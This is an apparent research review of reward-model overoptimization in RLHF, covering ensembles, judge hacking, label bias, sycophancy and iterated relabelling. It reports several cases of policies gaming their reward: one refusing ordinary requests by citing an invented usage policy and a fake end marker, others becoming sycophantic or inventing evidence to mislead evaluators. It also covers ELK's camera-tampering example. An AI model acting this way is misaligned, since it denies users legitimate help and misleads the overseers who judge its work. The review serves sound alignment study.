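The larger reward model added about 1.2 points to the average with four responses per prompt and about half a point with sixteen. On reasoning tasks, training a policy with the reward models improved results much less than using the same models to pick the best of n responses. I would expect some gap, because best-of-n draws n responses for each question, while the trained policy gives only one.

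On AlignBench, a test of general chat in Chinese, the smaller reward model produced the better policy. Hou and colleagues suggest that the larger one had fitted noise in the preference labels. They didn't test this explanation, but it is consistent with *WorldPM*, where scale helped with correctness but not with taste.

Over more than 200,000 prompts, the proxy reward rose steadily while scores on most reasoning tasks improved early and then levelled off, so further training didn't close the gap between them. Larger policies also gained less from a fixed 32B reward model, improving by an average of 4.4% at 9B and 1.9% at 200B. Errors in the reward model could explain the smaller gain, but so could the larger policy's better starting point, which left it less room to improve.

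Results are more encouraging in image generation, where *RewardDance* (2025) scaled reward models from 1B to 26B parameters and found a strong positive correlation between reward model size and output quality.

### What averaging reward models removes

Another use for extra computing power is to train several reward models and combine their scores. This works to the extent that their mistakes differ. If each model's error has a variance of 1 and the correlation between any two models' errors is $\rho$, the average of $k$ models has an error variance of

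$$\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}$$

With $\rho$ = 0.5, five models reduce the variance to 0.6, and no number of models can reduce it below 0.5.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, measured how much reward models trained on the same preference labels agree. At each of three sizes, they pretrained five language models that differed only in random seed, then fine-tuned each one five times on those labels. The 25 reward models at each size had almost identical accuracy on held-out labels, but two with different pretraining seeds disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 responses was best. The labels had left the models' behaviour on unusual responses largely undetermined.

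Averaging several reward models helped. In best-of-n summarization of Reddit posts, summaries chosen with a single 3B reward model beat the starting policy's in 85.3% of comparisons, according to a larger reward model. The win rate was 87.3% with an average of five models that shared the same pretraining and 90% with an average of five pretrained separately. Under reinforcement learning, the larger model's score sometimes fell as the proxy reward rose. This was most common with single reward models and rarest with separately pretrained ensembles, where it happened only with the smallest models.

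But Eisenstein and colleagues also found five kinds of reward hacking that averaging didn't prevent:

- A chatbot trained to be helpful gave about half of its answers as lists. In the preference data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers were lists.
- Reddit summaries doubled in length.
- The longest passage of text shared with the original post also doubled.
- When the reward was for factual consistency, summaries of news articles became shorter.
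- Those news summaries also contained fewer numbers.

Taking the lowest score from an ensemble of reward models, or subtracting a penalty for disagreement, doesn't help when every model gives the bad response a high score. Ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad training examples, but far from the training data the models can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

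All five members learned from the same labels, so an error they share may come from an accident of that sample rather than from errors in the labels. For example, labellers hadn't preferred lists more often than they rejected them, which suggests a coverage gap that labels on list-heavy answers might close. The longer summaries are harder to classify, because labellers did slightly prefer length and optimization exaggerated the preference.

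Pretraining each ensemble member separately takes a lot of compute. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews designs that need less, including several output layers on one shared network. In one comparison it cites, ensembles whose members differed by small sets of added weights resisted reward hacking better than ensembles whose members differed only in the output layer. This fits the formula, since members that share less of the network should have less correlated errors.

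*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* hypothesizes that errors persist because a reward model compresses many human aims into a simple score, so a valid proof and a fabricated one can receive the same number. However, the survey also represents the true goal as one number per response, so compression to a number can't be the problem in itself. The errors arise because the evaluator either lacks information or can't use the information it has, and a larger model can fix only the second problem.

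### Accuracy and the policy it produces

Developers usually choose a reward model by its accuracy. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* proved that a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice for best-of-n, but in reinforcement learning the spread of the scores matters too.

The same study also found that accuracy depends heavily on whose responses the test contains. It used reward models trained on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and responses from a standard dataset, plus a perfectly accurate model with its scores squeezed together.

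| Reward model | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on the dataset's responses | Variance of scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's responses | 66.0% | 63.0% | 0.63 |
| Half and half | 64.0% | 75.8% | 0.56 |
| Trained only on the dataset's responses | 58.7% | 76.2% | 0.31 |
| Perfect ranking, squeezed scores | 100% | 100% | 0.11 |

An ordinary benchmark would rank the third model above the first two, but models that were accurate on the dataset and not on the policy's responses were poor training signals and tended to cause reward hacking. The perfectly accurate model whose scores were compressed into a narrow range also improved the policy more slowly than less accurate models did. However, that model was artificial, and with long enough training, true reward levelled off sooner under the imperfect models and could fall.

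Benchmark studies find the same difference between best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 100 reward models on picking the correct answer out of four. Scores predicted best-of-n results well but were a weaker guide to reinforcement learning, where a high-scoring reward model could produce a much worse policy if the policy came from a different model family. The top-scoring reward model had 8B parameters and beat several 70B models, so size alone doesn't determine accuracy.

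The link is even weaker for individual tastes. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) compared its ranking of reward models with the quality of their results and found a rank correlation of 0.26 for best-of-n and 0.37 for reinforcement learning, where 1 is perfect agreement. Two alternative benchmarks had correlations between 0.03 and 0.14.

### Larger judges and checkable answers

Most of these experiments use another model as the standard of truth. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, instead used school mathematics problems with known answers. A language model judged each solution without seeing the correct answer, and the policy trained on the judge's verdicts. The table shows a 0.5B policy under three judges from the same family. Wang set each judge's threshold so that it initially accepted 80% of correct solutions.

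| Judge | Wrong solutions accepted, at start | Wrong solutions accepted, steps 101–150 | Policy's accuracy, start | Policy's accuracy, step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 45% | 99% | 33% | 9% |
| 3B | 27% | 86% | 33% | 25% |
| 7B | 16% | 47% | 33% | 33% |

The larger judges were harder to fool, as we would expect if capacity error was part of the problem. But even the 7B judge came to accept nearly half of the wrong solutions. One accepted solution, from a 1.5B policy, was correct until the last line, where the policy added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41.

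Across 12 combinations of policy and judge, average accuracy never rose by more than 4 percentage points. When Wang rewarded actual correctness instead, the 1.5B policy gained 5.4 points, so the judges had limited its improvement. The 0.5B policy showed no clear gain even then, so the judge explains its decline but not its failure to improve. Judges that were initially better at distinguishing correct solutions from wrong ones were generally fooled less, but size didn't reliably predict this across model families. Three judges of 7B to 8B ended up accepting 47%, 76% and 89% of the 0.5B policy's wrong solutions.

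### Judges that reason before scoring

A judge can also use more compute by reasoning before it scores. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used a 120B reasoning model as the gold judge and trained smaller judges on its scores. Among judges that scored immediately, larger ones delayed reward hacking and gave a higher peak, but at all four sizes, from 1.7B to 14B, every policy showed severe reward hacking by the end.

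Some of the reasoning judges gave very different results despite similar agreement with the gold judge on a fixed test set. On the scale below, 100 is perfect agreement.

| Judge | Agreement with gold judge | Policy's gold score late in training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, immediate | 87.8 | Falls |
| 14B, immediate, with written criteria for each prompt | 89.7 | Falls |
| 8B, reasoning, trained only on the gold judge's scores | 86.0 | Falls |
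| 4B, reasoning, also trained to copy the gold judge's reasoning | 85.9 | Rises |
| 8B, reasoning, also trained to copy the gold judge's reasoning | 89.3 | Rises |

Although the last two judges had solved overoptimization by the usual definition, Liu and colleagues read the responses and found that an 8B policy trained under the 4B reasoning judge had learned to refuse ordinary requests, such as one for a short essay on good habits. The model cited a usage policy that it had made up to forbid exactly that request, then added a fake end-of-response marker and a note praising the refusal. All 100 responses that the researchers inspected used this strategy.

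The gold judge gave these responses high scores, even after the researchers rewrote its instructions to warn against the trick. The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, which was not used in training. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the policy beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time on Arena Hard's creative writing prompts.

Raychev and colleagues found that immediate judges usually trained better policies than reasoning judges, which seems to contradict this result. But their gold judge answered immediately, and their reasoning judges were trained only on its verdicts. In both studies, the judges that did best reached a verdict in the same way as the gold judge. They may also have shared more of its errors. If so, a policy that learned to exploit the smaller judge's errors would also exploit the gold judge's, and its gold score would rise without any improvement in its answers.

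## When the labels themselves reward the wrong thing

When people supply the labels, their judgement takes the place of the gold model, and it can be wrong too. The argument that scale cannot fix this has four premises:

1. With unlimited labels and a large enough reward model, the proxy reward matches the labellers' judgement.
2. That judgement systematically overvalues some feature of the responses.
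3. Optimization can give the responses more of that feature.
4. Past some point, the extra harm from the feature outweighs any improvement that comes with it.

If all four premises hold, a policy optimized hard enough gets worse, no matter how many labels of the same kind developers collect. The first premise is a mathematical result if labellers' choices follow the Bradley-Terry model. The other three are empirical, and the fourth is easy to overlook.

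### A perfectly learned score that still fails

An invented example shows how the premises work together. Each response has a quality $q$ and an amount of flattery $f$. Among the starting policy's responses, the two are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Labellers enjoy some flattery, so their labels follow the score

$$r = q + 0.5f$$

The developers want

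$$u = q - 0.5f^2$$

A little flattery hardly matters to them, but a lot of it ruins the answer, and so does a lot of rudeness (negative $f$).

The reward model has learned $r$ exactly. With normal distributions, spending $K$ nats on the ideal penalized policy moves the average response a distance $s = \sqrt{2K}$ in the direction in which $r$ rises fastest, and leaves the spread unchanged. That direction has half a unit of flattery for each unit of quality. Average quality therefore rises by $0.894s$ and average flattery by $0.447s$, which adds $0.2s^2$ to the average of $f^2$. The change in true value is

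$$\Delta u = 0.894s - 0.1s^2$$

| KL (nats) | Rise in proxy reward | Average quality | Average flattery | Change in true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 2.5 | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 4 | 2 | **2.0** |
| 22.5 | 7.5 | 6 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 40 | 10.0 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| 62.5 | 12.5 | 10 | 5 | −2.5 |

True value peaks at 10 nats and returns to its starting level at 40, even though the reward model has no finite-sample error. The curve has exactly the form that Gao and colleagues fitted to best-of-n, with $\alpha$ = 1.26 and $\beta$ = 0.2. Their experiments produced that shape without label error, and here label error alone produces it, so we can't tell from a curve's shape which error caused it.

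With fewer labels, the reward model's score might also contain independent, normally distributed noise, say with a variance of 0.75. The peak would then come at 16 nats instead of 10, but it would be just as high, because the best balance is still a quality of 4 and a flattery of 2. At 40 nats, the noisy reward model would leave the policy 1.3 points better than at the start, while the noise-free one would leave it no better. More labels make optimization more efficient in this example, so the policy reaches the peak and declines from it sooner.

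Label error can also do little harm. If flattery did not reduce true value, so that $u = q$, true value would rise by $0.894s$ at every pressure. The labels would still be wrong, but the developers would lose only 11% of the gain from optimizing quality directly. As with the milder Gaussian noise described earlier, 80% of each gain in proxy reward would be a gain in true value.

Harm proportional to flattery doesn't produce a peak either. With $u = q - cf$, true value rises steadily if $c$ is below 2 and falls from the start if $c$ is above 2. The harm has to grow faster than the benefit for true value to rise and then fall. Finding a bias in preference labels therefore establishes only the second premise, and evidence for the fourth has to come from how optimized policies behave.

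### Agreement with the user

The best-studied candidate for such a bias is sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for its source in 15,000 pairs of responses from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, a dataset of crowd-workers' choices. GPT-4 compared the responses in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or more assertive. The researchers then used only those features to predict the crowd-workers' choices and were right on 71.3% of held-out pairs, about as often as a 52B reward model trained on the same dataset.

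Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the most predictive features, though not always the top one. The effect was modest, since no single feature changed a response's probability of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. Being truthful also made it more likely to win.

A second experiment compared replies that corrected a user's misconception with sycophantic replies that agreed with it. Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. To make the sycophantic replies persuasive, they used a reward model to select each one from 4,096 attempts. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored these replies above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the sycophantic reply, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the sycophantic reply higher 45%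 of the time.

Five crowd-workers without internet access then compared each sycophantic reply with a correction that included an explanation. They too usually preferred the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The workers were not the users who held the mistaken beliefs, which should have made their judgements more reliable.

Sharma and colleagues point out that if people prefer the truthful reply, collecting more feedback would be enough to improve the reward model. Whether more feedback helps on a given question depends on whether labellers pick the truth more often than not. Suppose each labeller picks the truth 55% of the time on one misconception and 45% of the time on a harder one. A majority of five labellers is right 59% of the time on the first and 41% on the second. With 1,001 labellers, the majority is right 99.9% of the time on the first and 0.1% on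 the second.

A larger study from Meta found a weaker and less uniform bias. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, argue that earlier work often counted all agreement as sycophancy, even when the user was right. They used a language model to judge whether the user's claim was valid and to rate each response's agreement with it on a seven-step scale. The model's judgements of whether agreement was inappropriate matched the majority of three human raters on 92% of 299 test items.

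The table shows how often the preferred response was the more agreeable one, minus how often it was the less agreeable one, in percentage points.

| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (crowd-workers acting as users) | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena (real users) | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment (people in five countries) | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

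In HH-RLHF, the dataset that Sharma and colleagues used, labellers favoured agreement mostly where it was deserved. The Chatbot Arena data is more worrying, because users favoured agreement most strongly when their moral claims were invalid. In Community Alignment, labellers slightly preferred the less agreeable response to invalid moral claims.

These differences are a problem for *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026), which gives the most sweeping version of the persistent view. It argues that a choice between two responses can't express everything a labeller cares about, but still captures agreement with the user, and concludes that "No amount of preference data can eliminate this problem". But Community Alignment also consists of comparisons, and its labellers didn't share the bias. The evidence fits a narrower claim, that more labels from people who reward unwarranted agreement won't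 remove that bias.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise the possibility that some sycophancy comes even from accurate labels. If most users in a dataset make valid claims, labellers will correctly prefer agreement, and the reward model may learn that agreement is good in general. This would be finite-sample error, which labels on false claims would reduce.

### How optimization amplifies a small preference

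Optimization can enlarge a ten-point margin. Excluding ties, the more agreeable response in HH-RLHF won 59% of the time, which is a score difference of 0.35 in the Bradley-Terry model. Suppose this whole difference went into a reward model as a bonus for agreement, and the starting policy agreed with users half the time. With a KL penalty weight of 0.1, the optimal policy would agree 97% of the time. The same calculation for Community Alignment gives 73%. Real reward models also score truthfulness and other qualities, which can make the policy agree less.

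Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when the pull towards agreement wins. Their analysis assumes unlimited labels and a reward model of unlimited size, so label error is the only kind left. They consider prompts in which the user holds a false belief, and divide the possible responses into those that agree and those that correct. The argument has three steps:

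1. Because the ideal policy weights responses by an exponential of their reward, agreement becomes more common exactly when that exponential is larger, on average, for agreeing responses than for correcting ones.
2. Under gentle optimization, this reduces to comparing the average rewards of the two groups.
3. If the Bradley-Terry model can represent the labellers' choices, agreeing responses have the higher average reward exactly when the log-odds of agreement beating correction are positive on average.

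Because of the third step, a rare strong preference can outweigh a frequent weak one. Suppose labellers prefer the agreeing response 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth. The average log-odds of preferring agreement are then about −0.1, so gentle optimization reduces sycophancy even though labellers lean towards agreement in most pairs. Strong optimization can instead increase sycophancy, because a few agreeing responses with extreme rewards can dominate the exponential average.

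How often the trained policy agrees also depends on the starting policy. Suppose every agreeing response scores one point more than every correcting one, and the penalty weight is 0.5. Training would then raise an agreement rate of 50% to 88%, but a rate of 1% to only 7%.

To see how common the problem is, the researchers used factual questions to which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing responses scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. Best-of-n sampling made the policy more sycophantic on those prompts as n grew, and less sycophantic on the others.

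This helps explain why Sharma and colleagues saw mixed results. Best-of-n against the Claude 2 reward model reduced two forms of sycophancy: changing an answer to suit the user's suggestion and repeating the user's mistakes. But during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, repeating mistakes and giving biased feedback on users' arguments both became more common. The effect of optimization depends on the prompts and responses it works on.

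The experiment doesn't isolate label error the way the theory does. Public reward models are limited in size and training data, so larger models and more data could remove some of the errors behind the 30% to 40%. Different reward models gave similar results, which suggests a shared cause such as the labels, but the models could also share gaps in their training data.

Sycophancy also has sources other than the labels. Sharma and colleagues found that it was present before reinforcement learning began, so earlier training probably contributed. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 finished models and found that placing a profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points, with no further training. They also trained a 3B model with an AI judge. Instructions that emphasized values such as empathy and supportiveness produced 3 points more inappropriate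 agreement than instructions that played them down. The researchers had picked values likely to have this effect, and randomly chosen values sometimes raised inappropriate agreement and sometimes lowered it.

The same mathematics applies to any shared bias. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) applies it to shifts in the labellers' state. A reward model could learn these shifts, and optimization could amplify them. The paper proposes a way to audit datasets for them.

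### Wrong answers that convince people

A sycophantic policy agrees with what the user already believes. A policy might also learn to make its own wrong answers more convincing, which would raise people's approval without making the answers more correct. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this on two tasks with known correct answers.

In the reading task, a 7B policy chose between two answers to a question about a long text and argued for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the programming task, a separate group had ten minutes to test a program. The 35 reading evaluators were mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and the 10 programming evaluators were students with Python experience. They earned more for correct judgements and didn't know whether a response came from before or after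 training.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model trained on Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, reward model trained for the task | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, two simplest tests as the reward | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely rose in any of the three settings. The trained policies invented more plausible evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their programs were harder to read, and many faulty ones passed every test the evaluators wrote. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, correctness improved and approval of wrong answers rose much less, which suggests that the reward caused the problem.

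However, the reward was unusually poor. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reward models for the reading task never saw the text that the questions were about, so they couldn't have recognized the right answer. The policy saw only the first 482 tokens (words or pieces of words) of texts that averaged about 5,000. In 86% to 88% of cases, GPT-4o judged that this wasn't enough to answer the question.

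The critics repeated one of the three settings, the reading task with the Chatbot Arena reward model. They supplied the full text, used a newer policy that could process it, and had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the reward hacking disappeared. When they kept the newer policy but cut the text again, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the proxy reward rose, so the original result was also sensitive to other details.

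Wen and colleagues stand by their claim in a reply printed with the forum version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They argue that developers with less computing power often have to shorten texts. They say they withheld the text from the task-specific reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long source.

That reply describes a real form of label error, but the repeated experiment is evidence that giving the reward model and the policy the missing information can remove the problem, even when ordinary users provide the labels. Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human evaluations or retrain the programming models, where shortened prompts affected about a third of the programming problems. The original human results are therefore still good evidence that optimized responses can fool people who are short of time, but weak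 evidence about how often ordinary RLHF produces such responses.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it had made the model too sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

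The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its early assessment, OpenAI said the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It said user ratings had probably amplified the shift because they sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, attributed the mistake to too much focus on short-term feedback.

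Such ratings come from ordinary use, so a shortage of labels probably didn't cause the problem. More thumbs-up data would have measured the same short-term reaction more precisely. The episode is also evidence for the fourth premise, since agreeableness that users rewarded in single answers became harmful when the model applied it everywhere. However, OpenAI changed several things at once and didn't publish an experiment that separates the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes.

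The usual checks missed the problem for a related reason. Automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update before release seemed to like it. That trial measured users' approval, so it shared the bias of the new training signal. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but no test measured sycophancy directly. OpenAI launched the update based on the positive results.

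Chandna and colleagues warn against treating users' ratings and paid labellers' judgements as equivalent. Paid labellers can follow instructions to reward corrections, but users may resent being corrected. Similarly, Shapira and colleagues conjecture that sycophancy increases when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the responses, because that person may believe the mistake it contains. The high margin for invalid moral claims in Chatbot Arena is consistent with this, but the datasets differ in too many other ways to confirm it.

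### Labellers who want different things

Labels can also mislead when every labeller is right about their own preferences but those preferences differ. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) gives the example of a population in which 60% prefer direct answers and 40% prefer answers with caveats. A policy trained on their combined labels will be direct and serve the minority badly.

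The combined labels can even favor the answer with the lower average value. Suppose 60% of people prefer the direct answer by 2 points each, and the other 40% prefer the cautious one by 4 points each. The cautious answer is then better by 0.4 points on average. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the majority chooses the direct answer 88% of the time and the minority chooses it 2% of the time. Each comparison counts equally, however strong the preference behind it, so the direct answer wins 54% of all comparisons, and a reward model trained on unlimited labels will score it higher.

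*Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) calls such unrecorded differences "hidden context". Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measured how much damage they can do. An alignment method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility of the policy it produces, given unlimited comparisons. Utilities run from 0 to 1, and a parameter $\beta$, unrelated to the KL penalty, sets how consistently people choose the option they value more.

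If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

At $\beta$ = 5 this is 2.5, so in the worst case a policy gets at most about 40% of the achievable average utility. RLHF can do much worse. With a limit on KL divergence, its distortion can grow exponentially with $\beta$, and it has no upper bound if the two responses in each pair aren't drawn independently. An alternative, Nash learning from human feedback, looks for a policy that wins on average at least half of its comparisons against any other policy, and it comes close to the best possible guarantee.

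These results are worst cases, and typical populations may lose far less. Random mistakes and differences in how strongly people care about a choice look alike in the data, but collecting more labels averages out only the mistakes. More comparisons from the same person could reveal the differences. Gölz and colleagues note that enough of them would recover that person's utilities up to a constant.

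### Do larger models copy mistakes more faithfully?

Some people expect label error to get worse with scale, because a larger model can learn the labellers' mistakes in more detail. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) gives the classic example of this worry. It describes an AI that predicts what cameras will show and chooses actions whose predicted footage looks good to people, including some that tamper with the cameras.

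In one version, the system guards a diamond. Developers train a separate component, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is safe. Its training data are people's answers in situations simple enough for them to understand. Two different kinds of reporter fit these data. A "direct translator" reports what the system has worked out about the diamond, while a "human simulator" reports what a person watching the footage would believe. Their answers differ only when the footage is misleading, which is when a true answer matters most.

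If people never made mistakes in the training data, the simulator and the translator would fit it equally well, but mistakes favour the simulator. Suppose people get 1% of the answers wrong, always for a reason the simulator can predict. The simulator then fits every label. The translator does best by giving the true answer a probability of 99%, which leaves it with an average loss of 0.056 nats per label.

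However, the simulator might be harder to learn. If that difficulty added a fixed penalty of 5,000 nats, training would favour the translator up to about 90,000 labels and the simulator after that. In this simplified picture, more labels of the same kind make training more likely to favour the simulator. The simulator could also be easier to learn than the translator, a case that Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* considers. *ELK prize results* also rejects a proposal to reward reporters whose answers vary with the system's internal state, because a human simulator could pass that test by using the state as a source of random numbers.

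In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns and colleagues at OpenAI trained large language models on labels from much smaller ones, which stood in for fallible people. The large models were usually more accurate than their supervisors, which would not have happened if they had copied the labels perfectly. Among the models trained this way, larger ones agreed with their supervisors' mistakes less often. The models had already learned a lot about the tasks in pretraining, so the labels may have mainly shown them which task to perform.

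This is good evidence against the general claim that larger models copy mistakes more faithfully. But the results were weakest for reward models, where training on weak labels recovered only about 10% of the difference between the small supervisor and a large model trained on correct labels. Accuracy also tended to peak early in training on the weak labels and then fall, which is consistent with the calculation about the human simulator. Burns and colleagues also warn that human mistakes may be easier to imitate than a small model's, because pretraining text is full of human beliefs.

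Results from studies with human feedback are also mixed. Larger reward models relied less on style in *WorldPM*, but Shapira and colleagues cite several studies in which sycophancy rose with the size of the language model. Those studies measured the policy rather than the reward model, and a larger policy may simply be better at inferring what the user believes. Of the five assistants Sharma and colleagues tested, GPT-4 was the least affected by a user's suggested answer.

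A large reward model may also reward mistakes that it can detect. Sharma and colleagues placed a request for truthful answers, and an acknowledgement of it, before the conversations that the Claude 2 reward model scored. With the same parameters, the model then selected more truthful responses, so it was already able to penalize at least some of the flattery but didn't do so by default.

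## Labelling what the optimized policy produces

New labels from the same people would repeat any mistakes those people share. The overfitting view is easier to defend for the other errors, because developers don't have to keep labelling the starting policy's responses. They can optimize the policy, ask people to compare its new responses, retrain the reward model on those comparisons and optimize again.

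### Where a label is worth most

If labellers are about evenly split between two kinds of response, the standard error of the estimated score difference after $m$ comparisons is roughly $2/\sqrt m$ points. Another 100 comparisons reduce the standard error from 0.0200 to 0.0199 for a familiar kind of pair that already has 10,000 comparisons, but from 0.63 to 0.19 for an unfamiliar kind that has only 10.

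Optimization also makes the reward model's mistakes much easier to find. Suppose the reward model overrates answers that end with an invented quotation, which the starting policy almost never writes. If the optimized policy ends half of its answers this way, about 50 of the next 100 comparisons will pair an answer that has such a quotation with one that doesn't. Developers can then correct the mistake with a few hundred labels, instead of the exponentially growing number they would need from the starting policy.

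The retrained reward model is then accurate on the kinds of answers the policy has just produced. But the next round of optimization moves the policy towards whatever the new reward model overrates most, perhaps answers that end with a needless table, and those may be rare in both sets of labels. Each round can open a new coverage gap, so retraining works only if the gaps shrink from round to round.

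### A formula for k rounds

Gao and colleagues used their reinforcement learning formula to estimate the benefit of relabelling. Suppose the policy travels a total distance $d$ in $k$ rounds of $d/k$ each, with a new reward model for every round. One round adds $(d/k)(\alpha - \beta\log(d/k))$ to gold reward, so $k$ rounds give

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta\log d + \beta\log k)$$

The gain over a single round is $\beta d\log k$. The derivation assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same in every round and that the distances from each round add together. Since $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, the second assumption means that two rounds of 4 nats each take the policy to $d = 4$, or 16 nats from where it started.

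With the illustrative values $\alpha$ = 1 and $\beta$ = 0.5, the formula gives:

| Rounds | Gold reward at 7.4 nats | KL at the peak (nats) | Gold reward at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.36 | 7.4 | 1.36 |
| 2 | 2.30 | 30 | 2.72 |
| 4 | 3.24 | 118 | 5.44 |
| 8 | 4.19 | 473 | 10.87 |

At a fixed distance, each doubling of the number of rounds, $k$, adds the same amount. If the distance is not limited, the peak rises in proportion to $k$. That rise can't continue forever, and Gao and colleagues expect the formula to fail once the rounds become very short.

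Relabelling leaves the $\alpha$ term unchanged. Gao and colleagues link that term to regressional Goodhart, so the same share of each gain is noise in every round. The formula also leaves out label error.

### Weekly relabelling at Anthropic

Some developers were already labelling new responses as their policies changed. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic retrained its reward models and policies roughly every week on crowd-workers' comparisons of the latest policies' responses. The HH-RLHF dataset comes from this project.

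Part of the motivation was an experiment in which the researchers split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, optimized a policy against one and scored its responses with both. The scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples. After that, the reward model used to optimize the policy gave higher scores than the other. Two reward models of the same size, trained on labels from the same crowd-workers, should share their capacity error and label error, so the difference between their scores mostly reflects finite-sample error. Mistakes that both models make would not show up in that difference.

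Bai and colleagues attributed the problem to a shortage of labelled high-scoring responses, and an optimized policy can produce such responses for labelling. Crowd-workers clearly preferred the policies trained with weekly relabelling, but those policies also had about 20% more data and better training settings. The researchers therefore ran a controlled experiment with two reward models, each trained on about 44,000 comparisons. One learned only from early models' responses, and the other from equal parts of early responses, responses selected by best-of-n, and responses from optimized policies. Crowd-workers clearly preferred the policy trained with the second reward model.

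This is good evidence that the source of the labels matters as well as their number. However, the crowd-workers who judged the result were the same kind of people who supplied the labels, so anything they wrongly liked would have counted as an improvement.

The newer responses were also harder for the reward model to rank. The final reward model predicted 74% of held-out labels on the early models' responses, 70% on the best-of-n responses and 67% on the optimized policies' responses. If labellers also disagree more about the newer responses, each label contains less information, which offsets some of the benefit of labelling them. Optimization also makes a policy's responses less varied. Anthropic partly addressed this by collecting comparisons from several versions of the policy at once.

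Relabelling can also fail because labellers are asked the wrong question. In the harmlessness data, crowd-workers chose the more harmful of two responses, so the labels covered bad behaviour thoroughly but contained little information about how to reply well to a harmful request. Some early policies recommended professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues concluded that crowd-workers should choose the best response instead.

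*RLHF Workflow* (2024), a guide to reproducing the method with open-source models, also credits repeated relabelling with improving Claude and Llama 2. It attributes the improvement to new data that includes responses outside the old distribution.

### Four simulated rounds

The experiment in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* had four rounds of relabelling. In each round, a 7B gold model labelled responses to 1,000 instructions. The policy and reward models were small, with 410 million parameters for the policy and 70 million or 160 million for the reward models.

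With labels from the first round only, gold reward collapsed beyond about 200 nats of KL and fell below zero. By the fourth round it stayed positive even at high KL, as long as each round restarted from the original policy. Pooling the labels from all four rounds worked best, but that also gave the reward model four times as much data. Reward models trained only on the latest round's labels also avoided the collapse with no more data than the first one, so much of the improvement must come from which outputs were labelled.

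The gap between proxy and gold reward narrowed from round to round. But the gains became small after the third round, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth under every method. The average scores also hid part of the problem, because the mismatch between the full distributions of proxy and gold scores grew again at high KL in every round.

These diminishing returns don't match the steady growth in the k-round formula. One possible reason is that the formula assumes each round continues from the previous round's policy. In the experiment, a policy trained this way overoptimized early and never recovered, and its average gold reward stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. Starting each round from a blend of earlier policies worked better, but runs that had overoptimized badly still didn't recover. However, each round in the experiment was long enough to cause overoptimization,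 while the formula assumes that developers divide the same distance into shorter steps. The results suggest that it is risky to continue from an overoptimized policy, but they don't show that many short rounds would fail.

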